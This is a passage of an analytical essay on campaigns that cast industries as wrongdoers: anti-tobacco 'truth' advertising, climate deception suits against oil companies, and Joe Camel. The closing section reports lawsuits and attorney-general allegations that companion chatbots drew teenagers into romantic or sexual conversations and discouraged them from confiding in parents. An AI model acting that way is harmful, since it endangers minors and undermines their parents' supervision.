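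The reviewers argued that the trials were too brief. Teenagers in a trial see a few advertisements once, while those exposed to the "truth" campaign saw its advertisements for years. In the Virginia trial, only 34 percent of participants correctly identified the theme of the anti-industry advertisements, and the only type of advertisement that worked was also the only type they remembered having seen before. The reviewers concluded that the strategy works best on whole populations, with heavy repetition.

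They may be right, but the trials are the only studies that isolate the effect of the accusation. Outside the laboratory, the "truth" campaign combined an attack on companies with a youth brand, concerts, T-shirts and a great deal of money, any of which could have produced the results. Two-thirds of the studies were cross-sectional, so they cannot easily show whether distrust of the companies leads people to reject smoking or results from not smoking. The American Legacy Foundation also paid for at least 12 of the evaluations of its own campaign. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of program evaluations, advises readers to treat the campaign's outcomes "with some caution".

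A later campaign makes it even harder to attribute lower youth smoking to the accusation itself. "The Real Cost", which the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2014, focused on what smoking does to the body and on loss of control through addiction. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people and also linked this campaign to lower odds of starting. Well-made advertising that people see often may reduce youth smoking whether or not it casts the industry as a villain.

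### Taxes, smoking bans and other explanations

Americans were smoking less long before California's campaign mocked tobacco executives on television. A timeline in the National Cancer Institute's *The Role of the Media* shows cigarette consumption per adult alongside the first Surgeon General's report on smoking, the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, the movement for nonsmokers' rights and a doubling of the federal cigarette tax, all of which preceded the campaign.

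Youth smoking had also peaked before "truth" began. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids dates the peak to the mid-1990s and says the decline sped up after 2000. Cigarette prices rose sharply after the 1998 settlement, as the companies passed its cost on to smokers. Meanwhile, states were enacting "an unprecedented number of cigarette tax increases and smoke-free workplace laws", according to the Campaign's *New Philip Morris Ads Aim to Avoid Real Change*.

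The strength of Farrelly's method is that a nationwide price rise cannot by itself explain why smoking fell faster where the "truth" campaign ran more heavily. State taxes, local smoking bans and geography are harder to rule out. The taxes and bans could have coincided with heavy advertising. Davis and colleagues note that cities tend to have fewer smokers than rural areas and to receive more "truth" advertising, which could make the campaign look more effective than it was.

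Governor Pete Wilson shut down California's anti-tobacco advertisements in January 1992 by refusing to sign the advertising agency's contract. The higher tax stayed in force and local programs continued, but the decline in tobacco consumption slowed. This suggests that the advertisements had an effect, although they included health messages as well as attacks on the industry.

Florida's record is more ambiguous. The state cut its program from $78 million to $1 million by 2003, and Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media*, tracked youth smoking through telephone surveys of 1,800 young people at a time. Smoking among those aged 16 and 17 fell from 20.6 to 13.4 percent during the campaign and to 9.9 percent in 2004, after it ended, then rose to 12.0 percent in 2006. The rise was only just significant on a one-sided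 test. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the campaign's effect lasted a few years in teenagers who had seen the advertisements when younger. They also report that smoking among those aged 15 and under rose from 7.0 to 10.5 percent in the first two years of the campaign before it fell.

Advocates have their own reason not to rest the case on advertising. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association conceded in its manifesto that public education changes attitudes better than behavior, while taxes and workplace smoking bans change behavior very effectively. It valued the attack on the industry mainly for making tobacco a more prominent issue, so that politicians would pass such laws. On this account, taxes are partly a result of the campaign as well as a rival explanation for its success.

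Evidence supports parts of that account. A systematic review, *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, includes a study in which young adults in states with aggressive anti-industry campaigns had 1.6 times the odds of believing that cigarette companies lie. The 2012 reviewers cite evidence that smokers who think about the companies' conduct are more willing to see them regulated. But nobody has measured how many tax increases or smoking bans would have failed without the charge of deceit. A cautious estimate is that anti-industry campaigns contributed modestly to the fall in youth smoking, and that their contribution to the laws is unknown but possibly larger.

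### Smokers as collateral damage

Some researchers object that denormalization shames the people it is meant to help. Smoking is now concentrated among poorer people, who often have less success quitting. *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation* describes smokers in Scotland and elsewhere who have come to feel ashamed of themselves, and reports that already marginalized people are affected most. The Norwegian paper *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* accepts that the approach has reduced smoking but cites growing evidence, mostly from interviews and other qualitative work, that it also stigmatizes those who still smoke.

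Defenders answer that most of this shame comes from measures against smoking, such as indoor bans and graphic warnings, not from attacks on companies. For this reason, the Non-Smokers' Rights Association wanted to use the word "denormalization" only for campaigns against the industry. It accused manufacturers of blurring the difference so they could pose as their customers' protectors. It also argued that accusing the industry of deceit relieves smokers' guilt, because they can tell themselves that somebody took advantage of them when they were young.

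Smokers who hear that a company cheated them have less to be ashamed of than smokers who hear that they are weak. But few people enjoy being called dupes, and the public gets both messages at once. Studies of stigma usually measure the combined effect, so they cannot show whether attacks on the industry reduce stigma or add to it.

### Calling a legal business a liar

Governments have found the strategy hard to sustain. In September 1994 Sandra Smoley, California's secretary of health and welfare, had workers paper over 190 billboards that read, "Are you choking on tobacco industry lies?" She later said it was offensive for a government to spend taxpayers' money calling a private industry a liar. That fall the state broadcast "Nicotine Soundbites", which replayed the executives' testimony to Congress and ended with the line "Do they think we're stupid?" R.J. Reynolds threatened to sue. Officials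 defended the advertisement in public but quietly stopped showing it.

Kimberly Belshé, who ran the state's health department, still believed in the approach. In a memo obtained by the Los Angeles Times (1996), she wrote that it was "impossible to combat the pathogen without going head-to-head with the industry". Yet the state released no new advertisements between September 1995 and March 1997, and adult smoking rose. Health groups revived the campaign with press conferences, public meetings and their own advertisements. Money also ran short elsewhere, and by 2009 funding for the national "truth" campaign had fallen by more than half from its 2001 peak.

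Smoley's objection has been much weaker since Kessler's ruling, because a state that calls the tobacco companies liars is now repeating a federal court's finding.

Jarman (2019) credits industry denormalization with helping activists win regulations around the world, including the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, an international treaty. The strategy works by singling out one industry, which conflicts with trade and investment agreements that generally require governments to treat businesses fairly and equally. Tobacco firms lost in the high courts of Australia and Uruguay over packaging rules, but such agreements gave them a separate way to challenge both countries.

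Both countries kept their rules. Jarman advises governments to prepare laws that would satisfy a trade tribunal's standards of good governance, and to use the treaty in their defense, because showing that an industry is wicked will not be enough. A record of deceit can explain why a government acted, but the government still has to show that the measure is sound.

### From cigarettes to vapes

California was still using the strategy in late 2026 and had extended the charge to vaping. UNDO says every big tobacco company owned at least one vaping brand by 2016, and it describes young people as the industry's "lab rats". The companies present vapes as "harm reduction" for adult smokers. UNDO calls this a scam, like filters and low-tar cigarettes before it.

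The precedent is strong. The companies sold "light" cigarettes to worried smokers as a healthier choice, which they were not, and Kessler's corrective statements covered low-tar cigarettes. Vapes are a harder case because most health researchers consider them substantially less harmful than cigarettes, although they can addict people who have never smoked and their long-term effects are not well known. A company that tells a lifelong smoker that switching to vapes will reduce the harm is probably telling the truth, even if it has lied about much else.

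The charge of deceit fits the claim that vaping is harmless better than the claim that it is less harmful than smoking. It also fits marketing that recruits teenagers, the complaint that made Joe Camel notorious. Campaigners who call the whole idea of reduced harm a lie risk their own credibility, since their case depends on being more honest than the industry. They could also discourage some smokers from switching to vaping.

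They also cannot assume that the results of "truth" will carry over, because its evaluators studied cigarettes and television. Colston and colleagues point out that young people now spend most of their media time online, where the vape maker Juul promoted its products on Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. UNDO has widened its list of culprits and tells readers that "Big Oil and Big Tech" have taken up the tobacco companies' methods.

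## Wrecking the climate: the fossil fuel industry as a rogue industry

In *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math* (McKibben, 2012), an essay for *Rolling Stone*, the environmental writer Bill McKibben argued that coal, oil and gas companies owned about five times as much fuel as anyone could safely burn, and that they meant to sell it. He called them "a rogue industry, reckless like no other force on Earth". By that September the essay had 112,000 Facebook likes and nearly 5,000 reader comments, according to Common Dreams (2012). His accusation did not depend on the companies having lied. The charge that oil companies had also deceived the public gained force in 2015, and dozens of American lawsuits now rely on it.

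### Five times too much fuel

McKibben took his numbers from diplomats, climate scientists and financial analysts:

- 2°C is the most warming that governments had said they would accept. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 endorsed this limit, and the 167 countries that signed it produced more than 87 percent of the world's carbon emissions.
- 565 gigatons (billion tons) is the carbon dioxide that people could still emit by midcentury with about four chances in five of staying below 2°C.
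- 2,795 gigatons is the carbon dioxide that would come from burning all the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas. The Carbon Tracker Initiative, a London team of analysts and environmentalists, had added up the holdings of companies and of countries, such as Venezuela and Kuwait, that act like companies.

The reserves, at 2,795 gigatons, were about five times the budget of 565. To stay within the budget, the owners would have to leave 80 percent of the reserves, or 2,230 gigatons, in the ground. The world emitted 31.6 gigatons in 2011. At that rate the budget would last 18 years and the reserves 88. McKibben expected emissions to grow, so he estimated that the budget would last 16 years.

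He admitted that the figures were rough, especially for coal and shale gas, but even if the true reserves were only half as large, they would still hold more than twice the budget.

The arithmetic implies that the business plan itself is morally wrong. A company's reserves support its share price and its borrowing. One estimate that McKibben quoted valued the world's reserves at $27 trillion, so keeping 80 percent of them underground would mean writing off about $20 trillion. An oil company could obey every law, never spill oil and still help wreck the climate by doing what its shareholders expected. The writer Naomi Klein told McKibben that campaigns press most companies to change particular bad practices, but that for fossil fuel firms "wrecking the planet is their business model". This kind of charge denies an industry's legitimacy, like the claim that every solvent plant must pollute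 its river, so no well-run oil company could serve as a counterexample.

But the sum applies to the industry as a whole and cannot show which firm has too much. McKibben reported that six large companies, including Exxon, BP and Shell, held reserves that would use up more than a quarter of the budget, though these made up only about 5 percent of the 2,795 gigatons. All six could sell all their reserves and the world could still stay below 2°C if nearly everyone else stopped selling. Each company can therefore say that its own reserves belong to the fifth that people may burn.

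Only governments can decide who stops. McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One", but the remedy he proposed was mild. He wanted a price on carbon, with the proceeds going to citizens in monthly checks, and he hoped that the companies might then turn into "true energy companies".

### A movement against yourself

McKibben was open about wanting a villain for practical reasons. Environmentalists had spent years asking people to change their light bulbs and asking politicians to act, while emissions kept rising. Most people like cheap flights and will not give them up while everyone else keeps flying. Since nearly everybody gains from cheap fuel, he wrote, fighting climate change had been like "trying to build a movement against yourself". Fast change would take a real movement, "and movements require enemies". He quoted John F. Kennedy's remark that the civil rights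 movement should thank God for Bull Connor, the Birmingham official whose police turned dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators.

The psychology of blame supports him on this point, because warming harms many people but the gas that causes it has no intentions. McKibben pointed to Rex Tillerson, then Exxon's chief executive. Tillerson accepted that the planet was warming, but he dismissed it as an "engineering problem" and planned to spend $37 billion a year looking for more oil and gas. He resembles the indifferent chairman in Knobe's experiment.

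But an enemy can be useful to a movement without being guilty, and when a campaigner admits he needs one, people may suspect he would have found one anywhere. McKibben's best answer is that his arithmetic, which anyone can check, does not depend on his strategy. The arithmetic can show that these companies own too much carbon, but calling them the enemy is a moral judgment that depends on what they knew and what else they did.

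### What Exxon knew

In 2012 McKibben had to infer that the companies understood the danger, from the scientists they employed and the leases they were buying in the melting Arctic. In 2015 journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. Campaigners adopted the slogan "Exxon Knew".

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) measured how much the company knew. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 projections of future temperatures, made between 1977 and 2003. They compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019 at the latest, and counted it as accurate if its difference from the observed trend was not statistically significant.

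By this test, 10 of the 16 projections (63 percent) were accurate. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, and when Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83 percent) were accurate. Another test, which corrected for wrong guesses about how much carbon dioxide people would emit, gave 75 percent by either count. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent models of the period.

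Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 100 percent means a perfect match, and zero means the forecast did no better than assuming no warming. The projections that Exxon's scientists modeled themselves averaged 72 percent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which did much to make global warming a public issue, scored between 38 and 66 percent.

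Meanwhile, Exxon's executives told the public that nobody could make such forecasts. In 2000 Lee Raymond, then the chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". As late as 2013, Tillerson stressed uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

This is strong evidence of deceit but weaker evidence of secrecy. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were scientific papers that anyone could read, and Exxon's scientists produced most of their models with academic colleagues. Supran and colleagues conclude that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists did, so governments could have known as much as the company. A smoker in 1953 had far less chance of learning what the cigarette makers knew. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to some of the lawsuits and supported divestment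 campaigns, but the documents are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

Documents are still emerging. Kusnetz (2026) reported in October, in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, that the Massachusetts attorney general had filed previously undisclosed papers on the company's internal deliberations.

Accusing the industry of deceit as well as recklessness changed the customer's role in the story. In McKibben's arithmetic, a motorist helps use up the carbon budget. If the seller misled her about the product, she becomes a victim, as the smoker did. Joe Biden compared the two industries in 2020, when he said the country should go after the fossil fuel industry "just like we did with the tobacco companies".

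As with tobacco, though, a charge of deceit leaves the trade itself untouched. A perfectly honest oil company would still own the same reserves.

### Selling the shares

McKibben's model was the 1980s campaign against companies doing business in apartheid South Africa, in which 155 American campuses eventually sold their holdings. His organization, 350.org, launched a similar campaign in 2012. Its goal, as quoted in The Conversation, was to "revoke the social license of the fossil fuel industry".

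Divestment is mainly a form of condemnation. When a university sells its Exxon shares, somebody else buys them and Exxon pumps the same oil. But the university can withdraw its approval by announcing that a decent institution should not profit from this business. Students accused their colleges of hypocrisy for teaching climate science while investing in the companies that were heating the planet.

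In 2017, 749 institutions had made some commitment to divest from fossil fuels, according to *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017). By October 2021 the total was 1,485, with assets of $39.2 trillion, according to *1485 institutions with assets over $39.2 Trillion have committed to divest* (2021) by Stand.earth, the campaign group that keeps the list. Four years later, Stand.earth gave CleanTechnica totals of 1,667 institutions and $40.76 trillion for its article *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025). Growth slowed sharply, with assets rising by only 4 percent in those four years.

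Campaigners for fossil fuel divestment often quote a total in the trillions of dollars, which is easy to misread. It counts all the assets of every institution that has pledged to divest, even if the pledge is only partial. A pension fund with $100 billion that agrees to sell $1 billion of coal shares adds $100 billion to the total, so the total doesn't measure how much stock anyone sold.

Universities took the charge more seriously than most. *Global university fossil fuel divestment ‘nearing tipping point’* (Times Higher Education, 2024) reported that almost two-thirds had said they would divest from carbon-intensive energy companies. They often gave less weight to moral reasons than students did. *Framing divestment* (Dordi, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,474 news articles on the subject from 2012 to 2021, counting which words appeared in the same sentence. Of the sentences that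 linked students with a motive, 72 percent used moral terms and the rest used financial ones, while the moral share for university leaders was 61 percent. The difference is modest, and both percentages probably understate how financial the argument was, because the study counted the word "climate" as a moral term.

Their examples are more informative than the counts. A student group at the University of Guelph in Canada had argued for years on moral and emotional grounds, but found that the economic case persuaded the university, especially in 2020, when oil prices collapsed. At American University in Washington, a student said that the moral argument had motivated the board and that the finances had finally allowed it to act. McGill and Harvard refused to divest at the time. They promised instead to cut carbon from their investments or to go carbon-neutral, which acknowledged a problem without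 treating the fossil fuel industry as the wrongdoer.

Divestment seems to have done the companies little financial damage. Dordi and colleagues cite three studies in which news of divestment moved fossil fuel companies' share prices, but a company's share price can fall without the company running short of money. A researcher told the German broadcaster DW that when some banks cut their lending, total finance for the sector stayed the same because "someone else stepped in". A campaigner quoted by Common Dreams put bank financing for fossil fuels at more than $900 billion in 2025.

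### How far the argument traveled

The campaign may have affected public debate more than it affected the companies. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, then at the University of Michigan, tested this in a 2019 study, which they summarize in The Conversation. They used software to map which topics appeared together in 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They were looking for a "radical flank effect", in which an extreme demand changes how people see the moderates on the same side. The effect is negative if the radicals discredit their whole side, and positive if they make the moderates look reasonable.

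Before the second half of 2012, divestment and McKibben were at the edge of the map. Over the following year they moved to the center, and moderate proposals such as a carbon tax moved with them. Coverage dipped in late 2014 and early 2015, but both stayed more prominent than before. Denial of climate change, which had been central to the conservative side of the American debate, became less prominent.

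Schifeling and Hoffman think the idea spread because people in finance could restate it in their own terms. "Keep it in the ground" became a warning about "stranded assets", meaning reserves that would lose their value if governments limited carbon. Business magazines and the governor of the Bank of England took this up. Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism itself, had much less effect on the coverage, perhaps because bankers couldn't restate its argument in financial terms. But the warning about stranded assets left out the moral accusation, since an investment can go bad without anyone having done wrong.

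The study shows that McKibben's campaign and the moderate proposals rose together, but not that one caused the other to rise. Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, in the middle of the rise, and would have put climate policy in the news anyway. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, one of the researchers says that few journalists were writing about cap-and-trade before the divestment campaign. But a cap-and-trade bill had passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010. Because the study starts in 2011, the rise it found in moderate policies may have been a recovery from an unusual low.

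There is also little research on when radicals help and when they hurt. *The Radical Flank Revisited* notes that no earlier study had tested what determines the direction of the effect.

News coverage also does not show what the public believes. People will blame oil companies for wrecking the climate only if they believe that burning oil is wrecking it, and Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to believe this. The charge therefore starts with a smaller potential audience than the charge against tobacco, whose victims belonged to both parties.

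Even Democrats have grown quieter about climate change. McKibben has complained of "climate hushing" by politicians whose consultants read the polls, according to MasterResource, a free-market blog that opposes him. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, titled a report "The First Rule About Solving Climate Change: Don't Say Climate Change". That advice concerns how prominent to make the issue and doesn't address whether the companies are guilty.

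### The budget runs down

Emissions kept rising despite the essay and the pledges. Even if they had stayed at their 2011 level, the world would have released 442 gigatons of carbon dioxide from 2012 to 2025, or 78 percent of McKibben's 565.

American policy has moved in the industry's favor. The Supreme Court recognized in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency had authority to regulate greenhouse gases, but the agency has since disavowed that authority. The Trump administration supports the oil companies in court. In September 2026, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits. Inside Climate News lists this development beside Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026).

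New York tried to make fossil fuel companies pay for climate measures through its Climate Change Superfund Act. Two federal judges have now ruled that the state overstepped its authority, as Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again* reports.

Nobody knows how much worse things would be without the campaign. But the industry still has a government willing to argue its case before the Supreme Court, which suggests that it has not lost its legitimacy.

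### Emissions or deception?

Nearly 60 state and local governments have sued fossil fuel companies for billions of dollars, according to a count by the companies reported in Claims Journal's *Facing Climate Lawsuits, Big Oil Again Turns to Supreme Court* (2026). The governments turned to state law after 2011, when the Supreme Court blocked suits under federal law that sought to force power companies to cut emissions.

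In the most important case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, accusing them of misleading the public about the climate while continuing to promote their products. The case has not reached trial. The Supreme Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026, about whether federal law bars such claims.

Much of the hearing was about which wrong Boulder was alleging. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, said, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers" (quoted in Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). The companies want the court to see the case as one state's attempt to regulate the whole world's pollution. Justice Elena Kagan compared Boulder's claims of deception to the cases against tobacco and opioid makers, but later suggested that its theory seemed to rest on "excessive emissions".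 Justice Brett Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" against states in disputes over pollution that crosses their borders.

Boulder needs to allege both deception and emissions. If it alleged only emissions, the suit would look like an attempt to set climate policy through the courts. Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit* describes the companies' warning that juries would end up deciding energy policy. If Boulder alleged only deception, it would have no damage to show, because misleading advertisements do not themselves cause physical harm. Its lawyers therefore have to prove that the deception led people to burn more fuel than they otherwise would have.

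The case was still undecided in early December 2026. Several justices doubted the companies' broadest argument, that the structure of the Constitution alone forbids these suits. Others asked whether the court should be hearing the case so early. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so a 4–4 tie is possible, which would leave in place the Colorado ruling that let the suit proceed.

State judges have meanwhile let other cases go forward. In July 2026 a Washington State judge refused to dismiss a suit by Misti Leon, whose mother died of overheating in June 2021, when the temperature reached 108°F. Yoder (2026) reports in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* that scientists judged that heat wave "virtually impossible" without climate change. In November an Oregon judge rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit over the same heat wave and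 other harms. Multnomah County (2026), which brought the suit, is seeking more than $51 billion.

Leon's suit ties the charge to a single named victim, which McKibben's arithmetic did not, but this also makes causation harder to prove. A court would have to connect one death on one afternoon to changes in the atmosphere, then to decades of fuel sales, and then to what a handful of companies said about them. Surviving a motion to dismiss only allows the plaintiff to try to prove that connection.

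### Does everyone who burns fuel share the blame?

Oil does little to the climate until somebody burns it. Drivers, airlines, farmers and power stations do most of the burning, and they benefit from it. If the sellers are rogues, it seems the buyers must be too. The charge against arms makers faced the same objection when Nye began blaming a war boom that much of the country had shared in. Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor who backs the oil companies, gave the objection a legal form when he warned an audience that if Boulder can make two companies liable, it can make "thousands of others" liable too. The idea of a personal carbon footprint likewise places responsibility on consumers.

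McKibben anticipated this objection and replied that the companies do not simply serve the world's appetites, because "they help create the boundaries of that world". They could release their main waste product, carbon dioxide, into the air for free, and they fought to keep doing so. In 2009 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that urged the government not to regulate carbon, outspent both national party committees on politics. Carmakers had enough political power to hold off stricter mileage rules for decades, until a financial crisis weakened them. During that time, drivers could choose among the cars on sale but had no say in how much fuel the whole fleet burned.

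The reply is convincing about delay. Customers share responsibility for whatever is wrong with selling gasoline, because they choose to buy it. But they don't share the blame for misleading the public or lobbying against a carbon tax, because they had no part in either, and the companies misled many of them.

The rogue-industry frame is less convincing about demand, as examples in McKibben's own essay show. Barack Obama promised to "keep drilling everywhere we can". Canada withdrew from the Kyoto climate treaty after rising prices made its tar sands worth digging up. China's emissions grew by 9.3 percent in 2011, which American lobbying can hardly explain. Governments wanted the fuel because their citizens wanted what it could do, and in Venezuela and Kuwait the government owned the oil company. Even with honest companies and no lobbying, the world would probably have burned a great deal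 of oil, although it might have started to cut back sooner.

Another problem with the objection is that the people who burn the fuel are often not the ones who suffer for it. Poor countries that have emitted very little face some of the worst damage, and at Copenhagen a spokesman for small island nations warned that some would "flat-out disappear". The citizens of these countries did not choose this risk and got little of the benefit, so they have a complaint against the companies and a similar one against drivers in rich countries.

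## Harming children: from Joe Camel to companion chatbots

Children are the hardest victims for a company to blame. In the 1990s campaigners accused the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds of using a cartoon camel to recruit children to smoke. Parents and state attorneys general now accuse AI companies of endangering children with companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants. In both cases the companies changed what they offered to minors and kept their adult business.

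### Why free choice is no defense

Accusers have to explain why an adult's choice to smoke does not excuse the seller, but they hardly need to when the smoker is a child. A six-year-old could hear every fact about lung cancer and still be unable to weigh the risk against looking grown-up right away. The law therefore bars shops from selling cigarettes to children and lets children back out of most contracts.

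This argument weakens as children get older. A 17-year-old can understand a warning about as well as many adults, and the law sets the limit at 18 partly because it has to set one somewhere. The chatbot cases mostly concern teenagers, so they are harder than cases about preschoolers would be.

Companies tend to respond by pointing to parents, who can consent on a child's behalf and are supposed to supervise. They seldom argue that the child chose the risk. Pointing to parents is fair when parents can see what is going on, but no parent can hide every billboard, and a conversation with a chatbot is private. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from sharing it with their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

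Politicians of both parties make this charge. In August 2025, a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal documents in which Meta allowed its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. That November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

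### Old Joe and Mickey Mouse

R.J. Reynolds introduced Old Joe, better known as Joe Camel, to its American advertisements in 1988. He was a "smooth character" in the style of James Bond and appeared on billboards, T-shirts and caps. The company maintained that he was meant to persuade adult smokers to switch brands.

In December 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published research that made this hard to believe. Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues (1991), in *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, tested 229 children at ten preschools in Augusta and Atlanta, Georgia. In a matching game, a researcher named the 12 products on a board, then handed each child 22 logo cards, one at a time, to place on the right product. The researcher said "That's good" after every card, right or wrong, so the children got no hints. A child who guessed would be right 8.3 percent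 of the time.

Of the children, 51.1 percent matched Old Joe with a cigarette, close to the rates for matching the Chevrolet and Ford logos with a car. Recognition rose from 30.4 percent among three-year-olds to 91.3 percent among six-year-olds, who knew Old Joe about as well as they knew the Disney Channel's Mickey Mouse silhouette. Only 10 percent of the children matched the Surgeon General's health warning with a cigarette. Children who lived with a smoker knew the cigarette logos no better than those who didn't, which suggests that the children had learned the logos from advertising.

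The famous comparison with Mickey Mouse is based on only 23 six-year-olds, so 91.3 percent means 21 children. In the whole sample, 91.7 percent knew the Disney logo, far more than knew Old Joe. The sample also left out children who did not attend preschool. The American Cancer Society and Doctors Ought to Care, an anti-smoking group, funded part of the study, although the matching game is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

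### Did the camel make anyone smoke?

Children who knew what Old Joe sold would not necessarily smoke, and Fischer and colleagues wrote that it was "obviously impossible to predict" how the advertising might affect their later smoking. An abstract of *The relationship between cartoon trade character recognition and attitude toward product category* (1995), another study of children aged three to six, also reports high recognition of Joe Camel. For products other than cigarettes, older children both recognized the character more often and liked the product more.

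Surveys of teenagers provided better evidence, because some teenagers already smoked. For *RJR Nabisco's Cartoon Camel Promotes Camel Cigarettes to Children* (1991), DiFranza, Richards and colleagues surveyed 1,055 high school students in five states and 345 adults renewing their driver's licenses in Massachusetts. They showed everyone an Old Joe advertisement with the product and brand hidden. Among the students, 97.5 percent could name the product and 93.6 percent the brand, compared with 67.0 and 57.7 percent of the adults. The advertisements looked "cool" to 58.0 percent of the students and 39.9 percent of the adults.

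The most damaging figure was DiFranza and colleagues' calculation that illegal sales of Camels to minors had grown from $6 million to $476 million a year. In seven surveys before the campaign, less than 0.5 percent of young smokers had preferred Camel. Three years into the campaign, 32.8 percent of the smokers under 18 in the new survey did.

These numbers are probably too high for the country. The earlier surveys covered Georgia, Louisiana and Minnesota, but the new one included only Georgia from that group. It covered about 260 student smokers at five schools that agreed to take part, and Camel's share ranged from 21.8 percent in Massachusetts to 53.5 percent in New Mexico. R.J. Reynolds later put Camel's share of teenage smokers at 3.1 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Joe Camel’ Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,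 using national surveys, put it at 8.1 percent in 1989 and 13.3 percent in 1993. With a 13.3 percent share, DiFranza's formula would give sales of about $193 million.

Even a large rise in Camel's share does not prove that more children took up smoking. Teenagers who would otherwise have bought Marlboros could have bought Camels, which is the company's brand-switching argument applied to minors. DiFranza and colleagues found that nonsmokers who liked the advertisements were less firm about not smoking in future, but those already tempted to smoke may have liked the advertisements more.

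In *Tobacco Industry Promotion of Cigarettes and Adolescent Smoking* (1998), Pierce, Choi and colleagues followed 1,752 California adolescents who had never smoked and firmly expected not to. Choosing adolescents who were not yet tempted helped separate the effect of advertising from an existing interest in smoking. Three years later, those who had named a favorite cigarette advertisement at the start were nearly twice as likely to have moved toward smoking. This is good evidence that cigarette promotion recruited teenagers, but the study covers the whole industry's promotion and cannot isolate the effect of Joe Camel.

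DiFranza and colleagues thought the company's intentions did not matter for public health, because an advertisement that leads children to smoke does the same damage whatever its purpose. But intentions matter a great deal to a moral case against a company, and plaintiffs looked for evidence of them in the lawsuits.

### How the camel retired

In 1991 Janet Mangini, an anti-tobacco activist, sued R.J. Reynolds in San Francisco for marketing cigarettes to minors. Cities and counties later joined her. The suit forced the company to hand over internal documents, and her lawyers' *Mangini report* uses them to argue that R.J. Reynolds had long studied why people start smoking, despite its assurances to Congress and the public.

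The federal government moved more slowly. In May 1997 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 3 to 2 to charge that the campaign had led many young people to start or continue smoking. The vote reversed a 1994 recommendation to drop the matter, and new company records helped change the outcome, according to *FTC votes to send Joe Camel packing* (RCFP, 1997), a report by a press freedom group. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga* (1997), Azcuenaga found the charge intuitively believable but wrote that "intuition alone" was not a sufficient basis for a complaint.

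R.J. Reynolds called Joe Camel "the government's scapegoat", but the industry had already offered to drop him in settlement talks with the states, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ftc Moves To Snuff Out Joe Camel*. R.J. Reynolds withdrew him from American advertising that July. In September it settled the Mangini case for $10 million, of which Los Angeles received $1.5 million for a program to discourage teenage smoking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teen Anti-Smoking Program to Get Funds*.

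The 1998 settlement with the states banned cartoons from cigarette advertising. Its definition of a cartoon names Joe Camel but exempts drawings already on cigarette packs, so the ordinary camel on the front of the pack stayed. The FTC dropped its case in early 1999 because the settlement had achieved most of what the agency wanted. Neither the FTC's case nor Mangini's produced a verdict on whether Joe Camel had caused children to smoke. No court ruled on the companies' intentions until 2006, when Judge Kessler found that they had marketed cigarettes to young people while denying it.

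### Two deaths

The best-known chatbot cases followed the deaths of two boys. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Character.AI is a service where people chat with invented characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on a chatbot that played a romantic partner, that it had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that the company had released it without proper safeguards for minors.

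Character.AI expressed its condolences and announced new protections. In court it argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her ruling did not determine what had happened to Sewell. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

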